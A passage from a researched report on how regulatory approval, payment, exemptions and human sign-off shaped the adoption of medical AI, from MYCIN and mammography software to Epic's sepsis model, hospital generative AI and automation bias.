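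Ten cases were too few for MYCIN's lead over the best specialist to mean anything, but the study is good evidence that the program performed about as well as the specialists. The study measured whether experts approved of the advice, not whether patients recovered. By the time it was published, the team had stopped developing MYCIN's medical knowledge, and nobody ever tried the program on a hospital ward.

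### A draft policy with little to enforce

Since 1976, American law has required the FDA to regulate products for diagnosing disease, but the agency did not publish a draft policy on software until 1987. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the draft exempted several kinds of software from registration and from the requirement to notify the FDA before sale, including software that doctors wrote for their own practice and any product that left room for "competent human intervention". *Genetic database software as medical devices* explains that such products were exempt because a doctor could use clinical judgement to check their output.

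MYCIN and the Leeds program only advised doctors, so both would probably have qualified for the FDA's exemption. The FDA repeated the exemption in a 1989 draft policy, which it withdrew in 2005. *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) explains that software had become too varied for the draft policy. Until the withdrawal, the agency had few rules to enforce against advisory programs, and their makers did not have to register. Congress wrote a similar exemption into law in 2016. Britain had no general law on medical devices until the 1990s.

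### Typing, time and responsibility

MYCIN usually asked 50 or 60 questions, and the doctor had to type each answer. At 15 seconds each, 60 questions would take 15 minutes. The builders concluded that doctors would rather telephone a specialist. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building, but connecting the machines was too much trouble for a research project. Few hospitals could have supplied the answers by computer. *Medical applications of computers* (1984) reports that no truly paperless health care system existed, and attributes this more to people's difficulty in adapting to new routines than to the technology.

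The program also needed expensive computers that hospitals did not have, and it covered only meningitis and blood infections. Money ran short too, because medical funders wanted something ready for the wards, and after three years only agencies interested in AI research were still paying.

Liability and pride also contributed to the low use of these programs. A doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be negligent, so the builders thought an advisory program had to explain its advice. MYCIN could display the rules behind a question or a conclusion, but these were often hard to follow. Doctors at Stanford's teaching hospital either did not need help with antibiotics or did not want it, and the team rarely met doctors elsewhere who might have wanted it.

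The evidence for this list is limited because the team never offered MYCIN to working doctors and so never saw them refuse it. The team's next project, a cancer-treatment program called ONCOCIN, gives the list some support. They chose a field in which doctors already filled in a standard chart, and they replaced typing with a special keypad. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that doctors could be persuaded to use the program.

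In the British trial, doctors had a computer result in 75% of the cases where they were meant to have one, but research assistants had operated the machine in about two fifths of those. In a survey of users afterwards, 30% complained that the system took too long when they were busy. Only 5% disapproved of it on principle, and nearly all thought it should be more widely available. Resistance to computers as such was evidently not the main problem among these doctors, though those who disliked the system most may not have answered the survey.

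Cost was not an obvious problem either. A computer cost £2,500, plus £500 a year to maintain, and a part-time assistant cost about £3,000 a year. Even with an assistant at every hospital, that comes to £9,500 per hospital over two years, or £76,000 for all eight. Adams and colleagues put the direct savings at £210,000, but they concede that a freed bed may stand empty, and the calculation leaves out the doctors' time. The hospital also received the savings, while its most junior doctors did the extra work.

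### Did doctors set their own standard of proof?

A supporter of the proof view can object that doctors imposed their own assurance requirements by insisting on explanations or on results from a hospital like theirs. Critics of MYCIN's first evaluation did ask for a test outside Stanford. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine stages between the design of a program like MYCIN and its general release, including field tests and studies of large-scale usefulness, and notes that almost no program had reached a formal test of whether users would accept it.

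The objection is partly valid for the Leeds program. Sutton's results show that doctors were right to be cautious about a program tested elsewhere, and a rule requiring local validation would have protected hospitals from a mistake. The British trial was also open to doubt, because it compared two periods instead of assigning patients at random.

But missing evidence doesn't explain why the programs were hardly used before Sutton's study. By 1986 the Leeds program had far better evidence than most authorised AI devices have today, including data on burst appendices and deaths. Yet 14 years after the first results, Adams and colleagues still had to recommend wider use. Its users complained about the time it took. MYCIN's builders had expected strong performance on an important problem to be enough for doctors to adopt it, and later called that belief "naive". More proof of accuracy would not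 have shortened the consultation or connected the laboratory's computer. Even without those obstacles, though, an approval requirement might have held the programs back.

### Software that did spread

Computer readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, became routine in the same decades. The recording machine supplies the data and prints its interpretation above the trace, so the doctor doesn't have to enter any data and can correct the reading while looking at the trace.

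Programs that interpret electrocardiograms spread without outperforming experts. In 1991 Jos Willems and colleagues compared nine of them with eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases and found that the programs were generally less accurate, although the best came close to the best cardiologists. The FDA also regulates electrocardiographs as medical devices, so the software that spread faced more formal requirements than the advisory programs that did not spread.

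Drug-interaction alerts also use data that somebody has already entered. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks it against the patient's other prescriptions. *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* (2014) cites these checks as an example of software that has affected decisions in routine care. But in a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

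Alerts of this kind need electronic records, which most American hospitals lacked until the government paid for them. A 2009 law offered hospitals and doctors money for using certified electronic records and later penalized those that did not use them. To qualify for the money at first, recipients had to turn on checks for drug interactions.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals eligible for the subsidy with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric hospitals. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The two groups differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough that the subsidy probably caused most of the increase.

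The 2009 law added an assurance requirement, since the records had to be certified, yet adoption rose once somebody was paying. The complements view predicts this, though a supporter of the trust view could attribute some of the rise to certification. Certification covered what the records could do, but not whether all the advice in them was correct.

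## What official clearance did for medical AI

In the United States, companies have needed FDA authorisation since the 1990s to sell software that reads medical images. This software is therefore a better test of how a regulator's permission affects a product than MYCIN or the Leeds program, which never needed permission.

### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's three routes to authorisation require different evidence. For 510(k) clearance, a company compares its device with one already on sale in intended use, technology and performance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). AI companies usually run their programs on stored scans with known diagnoses, and seldom need a trial in patients. For a De Novo request, a company has to show that rules for the new type of device can control its risks, and later products can then use the device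 as their comparison. Premarket approval requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective.

| Route | AI devices listed, September 2026 | Typical time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 (96%) | Four to five months |
| De Novo | 40 (2.5%) | The FDA's goal is 150 days, not counting the applicant's time |
| Premarket approval | 21 (1.3%) | Eight to eleven months |

*The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) takes its counts from the FDA's list, on which 1,230 of the 1,614 devices belong to radiology. Yearly authorisations rose from six in 2015 to 335 in 2025. Like other device makers, AI companies prefer the easiest route, the 510(k). Emergo by UL's *US FDA issues 2025 annual report medical device regulatory activities* reports 3,238 clearances by 510(k) for devices of every kind in 2025, compared with 27 De Novo authorisations and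 41 premarket approvals.

The review times come mostly from FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), which covers all devices. Premarket approval applications that did not go to an outside panel took an average of 298 days if they arrived in fiscal 2023, 320 days for 2024 and 240 for 2025. The 2025 average will rise because 13 applications were still awaiting a decision. In three FDA offices, not including radiology, 510(k) reviews averaged 130 to 155 days for 2025, and applicants used between two fifths and half of that time to answer questions. These offices cleared 94–98% of the submissions they decided, although some companies withdrew before a decision. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) cites a median of 142 days for AI devices cleared in 2025.

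Few of these devices have gone through a trial in patients. Lunde could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial and found posted results for just 12. Some of this gap is harmless, since a program that outlines organs on a scan doesn't need a survival study. The lack of trials matters much more for software that changes a diagnosis.

### Mammography software

In 1998 the FDA gave premarket approval to ImageChecker, a program that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The radiologist read the images first, then looked at the marks and decided whether to call the woman back. The supporting evidence came largely from old films. Linda Warren Burhenne and colleagues collected films of 115 cancers that radiologists had missed but that were visible enough in hindsight to act on. The program marked 89 of them, or 77%.

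Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for mammograms read with such software in 2002. By 2008, 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms used it, up from 39% in 2004. Surveys by Keen and colleagues found that about 92% of digital mammography facilities had it in 2016.

Two large studies looked at how the software performed in practice. In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published results from 43 facilities in three states, covering 429,345 mammograms from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities began using the software during those years, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues published a comparison of 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. The mammograms were read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009.

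| | Fenton: before | Fenton: after | Lehman: without | Lehman: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The rise in false alarms in Fenton's study is unlikely to be chance, though the rise in cancers caught could easily be. False alarms rose by three percentage points, or about 30 per 1,000 mammograms, while cancers caught rose by 0.05 per 1,000. That is about 600 more false alarms for each extra cancer caught. Biopsies rose by a fifth. Lehman's study covered later years and digital images, which largely removes the possible objection that Fenton's seven facilities were still learning to use an early program on film. Lehman's study didn't assign women at random, but 107 of its radiologists read some mammograms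 with the software and some without, and they caught fewer cancers when they used it.

The approval study had shown that the program could mark a missed cancer, but not what radiologists would do with the marks. Suppose a program puts two false marks on each woman's images, and five women in 1,000 have cancer. The radiologist then has to dismiss 400 false marks for every cancer, and may well dismiss a true one too.

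Britain had better evidence for the software than the United States did, but used it less. In 2008 Fiona Gilbert and colleagues reported a trial that compared two radiologists with one radiologist using the software on the mammograms of the same 28,204 women. The two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers, and the one with the software found 198, with slightly more false alarms. The software could therefore have replaced the second radiologist, but the national screening programme kept both. The same kind of product became almost universal in the United States, where its use earned extra payment, which suggests that payment mattered more than either approval or evidence.

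### An eye test without a doctor

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. Its trial, published by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, was much closer to the intended use than the mammography study. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, where staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a few hours' training. Specialists elsewhere judged the same eyes from more detailed images. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the program detected more than mild disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of the others.

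About 24% of those patients had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the program would catch 209 of 240 cases, miss 31 and wrongly refer 71 people, so about three quarters of its referrals would be correct. The FDA authorised the program through the De Novo route in April 2018, three months after receiving the application.

A billing code for autonomous eye screening followed in January 2021, and a year later Medicare set a national price of about $45. Eric Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found about 15,000 for the test. Roughly 29 million American adults have diagnosed diabetes, and most should have an eye examination every year, so about 70 million examinations were due between January 2021 and June 2023. The claims amount to 0.02% of that total. Even if the database captured only a tenth of real use, the share would be 0.2%.

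A price doesn't make the test worthwhile for every clinic. If a clinic tests 300 patients a year at $45 and pays the software company $25 for each, it keeps $6,000. A $15,000 camera would take two and a half years to pay for itself, not counting staff time for taking the photographs. Photograph quality was another obstacle in Thai clinics, where a Google team found that a similar program rejected 21% of images as too poor to grade, often because the room was too bright. Nurses had to retake them or send patients to a specialist.

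Uptake is low even though the test can help more patients get their eyes examined. In a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes, Risa Wolf and colleagues found that everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those sent to an eye doctor.

### Where the insurance claims are

Wu and colleagues found only one other use of AI with more than 10,000 claims, the analysis of heart scans for coronary artery disease, which had about 67,000. Most of these were for HeartFlow's blood-flow analysis, which also dominated Zhang and colleagues' count. The FDA had authorised hundreds of AI devices by 2023, but both studies found substantial billed use of only one or two. Wu and colleagues also found more use in rich and urban areas and at academic hospitals.

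HeartFlow had both a source of payment and clinical evidence. The FDA authorised the service in 2014, and from January 2018 Medicare paid hospitals about $1,450 for each analysis. In one study of patients whose doctors were planning catheterisation, 73% of those receiving usual care had the procedure and turned out to have no serious blockage, compared with 12% of those who had the scan and analysis first. A later British trial with 1,400 patients found fewer catheterisations but no significant saving. The service also required little of hospitals, which send the company a scan they have already taken and receive a report.

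Insurance claims don't capture some of the software that hospitals are paid to use. In 2020 Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for a Viz.ai program that alerts specialists to a possible stroke. That payment was a temporary supplement to the hospital's fee, so it doesn't appear under the codes that Wu and colleagues searched. Hospitals get no separate payment for most radiology software, and they buy it only if they expect it to save time or attract patients.

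### Breast screening in Europe

Newer programs for reading mammograms have much better evidence than ImageChecker had. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The program scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with ordinary scores, and two read those with the highest scores, with suspicious areas marked.

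| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The second row, from the results published in January 2026, matters most for judging benefit, because cancers that appear between screenings tend to be the dangerous ones. The trial was designed to show that AI did not make this number much worse, and it did show that. The fall from 93 to 82 could be due to chance. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but prevented at most 11 from appearing between screenings, so most of the extra ones would probably have been found at the next screening or never caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths.

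European law had allowed sales of the program before the trial began in 2021, so the evidence that screening programmes most needed came after authorisation. Some programmes began using AI without waiting for that evidence. Denmark's Capital Region, which was short of breast radiologists, began using AI in late 2021 to send low-risk mammograms to a single reader. Its detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, and its radiologists had a third less reading to do. A Stockholm hospital replaced one of its two readers with AI in 2023. In Germany, radiologists at 12 sites could choose whether to use AI, and in a study of 463,094 women they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with it and 5.7 without it. England instead announced another trial in 2025, with nearly 700,000 women. The best-documented changes have come from regions and hospitals, often those with too few radiologists, before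 any national decision.

In September 2026 the company Vara obtained certification in 32 European countries for software that reports normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reviewing them (Blake, 2026, *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*). Screening programmes still have to decide whether to accept such reports.

Less reading has not meant fewer jobs for radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and average pay was about $520,000, up 48% since 2015. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Demand for scans has grown, and radiologists also consult with other doctors and perform procedures. But these figures are from before companies could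 sell software that writes whole reports.

### Language models

In June 2026 the company UpDoc announced what it called the first clearance of software that uses large language models to talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A pathway for clinical AI developers opens* (2026). In September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI.

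The two statements differ on what the FDA had cleared. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the doses, limits and targets, and the patient reports blood sugar by voice or text. A separate part of the program then calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* compares UpDoc with an older insulin calculator and never mentions a language model. Its entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable", though UpDoc tested whether patients and clinicians could use the program safely. The review took 85 days, from 29 September to 23 December 2025, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*.

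A company can therefore get a chatbot cleared through the easiest route if fixed rules make the medical decision. UpDoc's clearance gives much less guidance to a company whose chatbot makes the diagnosis itself. IntuitionLabs quotes the Cleveland Clinic's chief digital officer as saying the clearance "was an important factor" in the decision to try UpDoc's product. This gives some support to the trust view, though the result was a pilot.

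Several more ambitious tools have breakthrough designation, which gives a company priority and closer contact with reviewers but no permission to sell. One is Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The FDA still has no specific policy for such devices. Its discussion paper drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026).

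The proof view has a stronger case here than for image-reading software. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that many companies are sticking to products that device law doesn't cover until the FDA explains what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." Review times can't reflect this effect, because a company that never applies is never reviewed. Aidoc's chief executive, however, called specific guidance helpful but not critical.

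### Review, payment and integration

For the products that did reach the market, the wait for Medicare was much longer than a typical review.

| Product | Authorised | Medicare payment | Gap | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography software | 1998 | 2002 | About 4 years | 74% of Medicare screening mammograms by 2008 |
| HeartFlow | November 2014 | January 2018 | 3 years | About 67,000 claims for heart-scan AI by June 2023 |
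| Autonomous eye test | April 2018 | January 2022 (national price) | Nearly 4 years | About 15,000 claims by June 2023 |

To meet the FDA's requirement, a company must gather evidence as well as go through the review. Abràmoff's team began enrolling patients in January 2017, so the trial and review together took about 15 months, plus the time the company and the agency needed to agree on a design. Even without the requirement, the company would probably have needed a trial, because the American Medical Association, which issues the billing codes, also expects published evidence.

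The mammography software spread much further than the eye test, and payment doesn't explain the difference. Radiologists already had the images on a screen, and the software only added marks to them. A primary-care clinic that wants the eye test has to buy a camera, train somebody to use it and find time for the photographs. The claims data end only 17 months after Medicare set a national price, so use may have grown considerably since. But fitting the test into clinics' work was clearly still a problem after both authorisation and payment had been settled.

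Morgan Lewis' *New FDA digital health pilot same FDA enforcement discretion* (2025) notes that digital tools for managing chronic disease have often struggled to obtain regular payment, even with FDA authorisation. A Medicare programme, ACCESS, now offers to pay for care that uses them. Through a linked pilot, TEMPO, companies can ask the FDA not to enforce its premarket authorisation requirements while they collect patient data. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that two of the first four participants use generative AI. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for their uses in the pilot, according to its *Participant selected TEMPO digital health devices pilot*.

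TEMPO both relaxes review and supplies payment, so rapid growth among its participants would not show which change mattered. Comparing their products with authorised ones in ACCESS would be more informative, because Medicare pays for both groups but only the authorised products have been through review. If both groups of products spread slowly, the remaining obstacle is probably in the clinics.

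## How AI enters through exemptions and human sign-off

A company that does not want to wait for FDA review can often redesign its product to fit the 2016 exemption for software that advises doctors. Banks, insurers and courts also use many models that only advise. Assurance requirements may therefore affect which jobs AI does in these institutions more than whether they use it.

### Four tests for advice software

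The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 says that clinical decision support is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA explains in its 2026 guidance:

- The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
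- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

In its previous guidance, from 2022, the FDA treated software as a device if it gave one answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score. According to the law firm Covington, developers seemed to have to list several options even when only one made clinical sense.

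The January 2026 guidance relaxes this. The FDA still reads the law as treating a single specific answer as more than a recommendation, but it won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency can withdraw this concession at any time. Covington adds that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate".

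Some risk predictions now get the same treatment. A program may estimate a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without authorisation, but it needs authorisation if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation for the FDA, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that the 24-hour version fails the test of independent review because a doctor in a hurry can't check the reasoning. The FDA also accepts estimates of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but it does not say where the limit lies between 24 hours and 90 days.

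### One kidney program, judged twice

Suppose a company uses one statistical model of kidney disease in two products. The clinic version reads a patient's diagnoses, test results and blood pressure from past visits. It gives a family doctor a ranked list of next steps, such as repeating a urine test or referring the patient to a specialist. The hospital version reads hourly heart-rate and oxygen measurements and warns a nurse when a patient's kidneys may fail within a day.

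| Criterion | Clinic version | Ward version |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met, because the measurements come from separate visits | Failed, because hourly readings form a pattern |
| Ordinary medical information | Met | Failed, for the same reason |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met, with a list of options | Failed, because an alarm is a specific output |
| Basis open to review | Met, if the company explains the inputs, method and test results | Failed, because the nurse has no time to review it |
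| Result | Exempt | Device |

The company can sell the clinic version immediately, but it needs authorisation to sell the ward version. If the clinic version gave only a five-year risk of kidney failure, it would fail the third criterion, but the FDA would probably not take action.

The clinic version could also count as a device if the company withheld information about it from doctors. One of the FDA's examples is a program, trained on 100,000 cases, that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the company doesn't tell doctors enough about its inputs, its test data or the factors behind each result. The exemption therefore has its own assurance requirement, but the company presents its evidence to doctors instead of the FDA. A family doctor with ten minutes per patient is much less able to judge a validation study than an FDA reviewer.

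### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic released its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes from data already in the medical record, so hospitals had little to install, and hundreds adopted it.

The FDA lists sepsis alarms among its examples of devices. But *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (MedCity News, 2026) reports that many sepsis tools ran without FDA review as general decision support. According to the article, the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared came from a competitor of Epic in 2026, so Epic's own model had evidently been running for years without clearance.

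The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), came three years after the release. Researchers at the University of Michigan applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The model's AUC, the measure lenders use to judge credit scores, was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

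According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic dated the onset of sepsis from when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by detecting that a doctor was already worried. In a later study of 77,000 patients, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay. That fell to 53%, little better than chance, when the study used only predictions from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

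Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version in all four. False alarms were still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

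Even these figures somewhat overstate the model's performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of the model at a Massachusetts hospital group that had not yet decided whether to use it. The AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home, who are easy to rank below someone with sepsis.

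Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have had a reason to keep it, because a poor model can still help if staff have a good routine for responding to it. In a randomised trial at a Cleveland hospital, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues found that patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when emergency doctors and pharmacists were shown the first version's alerts. But most hospitals had no such trial to rely on.

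The competitor, Bayesian Health, took the formal route. The FDA received its application in March 2025 and cleared it in April 2026. The review took almost 14 months, about three times the usual wait for an AI device. Hospitals had been using Bayesian's technology for years by then, so the lack of clearance had not kept either company's product out of hospitals. Enforcing the rule against Epic in 2018 would probably have delayed a widely used product, but it would also have exposed the product's weakness before hundreds of hospitals came to depend on it.

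### Tools that need little proof

Hospitals have adopted generative AI quickly where it needs no authorisation. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI, up from 32% in 2024.

| Use of AI | Share of American hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Writing notes from recorded consultations | 73% |
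| Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Drafting messages to patients | 42% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% |

Light regulation only partly explains the spread of note-taking software. The software also saves time for the doctors who use it, needs no new equipment and doesn't depend on a new billing code. Image software needs FDA authorisation, yet more than half of hospitals use some. The survey also counts a hospital as a user however little it uses a tool. In a 2025 trial of 238 doctors by Paul Lukac and colleagues, those given note-taking software used it in only about a third of visits.

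Doctors can, without asking their hospital, adopt literature assistants that answer clinical questions from published research. OpenEvidence said in July 2025 that more than 40% of American doctors used its assistant daily and it handled 8.5 million consultations a month. If both figures are right, the average user consults it about once per working day.

Consumer chatbots are used far more. OpenAI said in January 2026 that 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Under the FDA's guidance, software that makes medical recommendations to patients is a device, so the law regulates advice to patients more strictly than the same advice to doctors. But whether software counts as a device depends on what the company intends it to do, and OpenAI says its health service is not for diagnosis or treatment. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance doesn't address health chatbots.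 The strict rule for patient software may push people towards general chatbots, which nobody has to validate for medical use.

Financial companies also start with tools for their staff. Bank of America said in 2025 that more than 90% of its employees used its internal assistant. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI in regulated industries* that the bank has about 140 uses of AI and prefers agents that work with "humans in the loop" for now. Supervisors left generative AI out of SR 26-2, but the bank still reviews every AI project for 16 kinds of risk. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms said that only 2% of their AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

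Insurers follow a similar pattern. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that generative AI wrote most of Allstate's emails to people making claims, and that staff checked them before sending. A wrong email can cause harm, but it is easier to correct than a wrong refusal to pay.

### Why the law wants a person to decide

Human sign-off keeps a person accountable for the decision. A patient can sue a doctor, and a licensing board can discipline one. A person can also consider facts the model never received, such as a patient's remark that she has stopped taking her tablets.

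Many laws now require human sign-off. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A California law in force since 2025 allows only a licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, so a health insurer can't leave that decision to an algorithm. The EU's AI Act calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

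Sign-off is also easy to legislate, because lawmakers don't have to decide how accurate a model must be. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign them.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticizes the FDA for citing only one paper, from 2004, to support its concern about automation bias. Stronger evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%.

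Showing doctors the basis for a recommendation may not help much, although the exemption requires it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians short descriptions of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI, and a deliberately biased model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also displayed the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The software read images, so it would not have been exempt. A written explanation might also work better than a highlighted picture.

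Clinicians also ignore good advice. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI read chest X-rays better than most of the radiologists in their experiment, but showing the radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Judges also often depart from risk scores.

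A simple calculation shows why reviewing an accurate model can make the results worse. Let *e* be the share of cases the model gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of the model's right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The final error rate is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose the reviewer corrects half the model's errors but changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, review reduces the error rate to 5% + 1.8% = 6.8%. If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, review raises the error rate to 0.5% + 1.98%, or about 2.5%. Review would lower the better model's error rate only if the reviewer made fewer than about one in 200 right answers wrong.

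In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Most of these experiments gave people little practice with the system, so experienced users may do better.

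### When review becomes nominal

A hospital could truthfully say that a doctor had approved every AI-drafted message, even if doctors had missed serious errors in some of them. Reviewers who see hundreds of good outputs have little reason to keep reading closely. In 2025 Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care doctors to edit AI drafts of replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and more than a third sent each faulty draft without changing a word.

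Time limits can have the same effect. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system that matched claims against lists of approved tests, and had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too short to review a patient's file. Cigna replied that the system was a simple way to speed up payment for routine tests.

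In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. A bank employee's signature is therefore not always enough to avoid the restriction on automated decisions.

Relying on AI can also weaken the skills that people need to review its output. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

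### Sound caution or unmeasured risk

Defenders of this arrangement can argue that it requires more proof where the danger is greater. The law treats a clumsy note, which a doctor can correct, differently from a false reassurance about sepsis, which may kill someone within hours. Institutions also learn how AI fails by using it for minor tasks first. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had tested all or most of them.

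Critics can reply that the exemption removes the means of finding out whether exempt software is safe. The FDA publishes a list of authorised AI devices, and their makers must report deaths and serious injuries. Makers of exempt software don't have to report these to the FDA, and no official list of their products exists. The hospitals' own tests are hard to judge, because the survey doesn't record how good the tests were or what the hospitals did about bad results. ONC also found that large hospitals were more likely than small ones to test for accuracy and bias. Researchers at a university hospital found the problems with Epic's first model, but most of the model's users had no researchers who could examine it.

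The defenders have the better argument about notes and office tools, where the user usually knows what the right answer should have been. Their argument is much weaker for risk scores. If a kidney score is badly wrong about a patient's next five years, the doctor who relied on it will notice nothing wrong at the time, and may no longer be treating the patient when the outcome is known.

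## Can proof be made faster?

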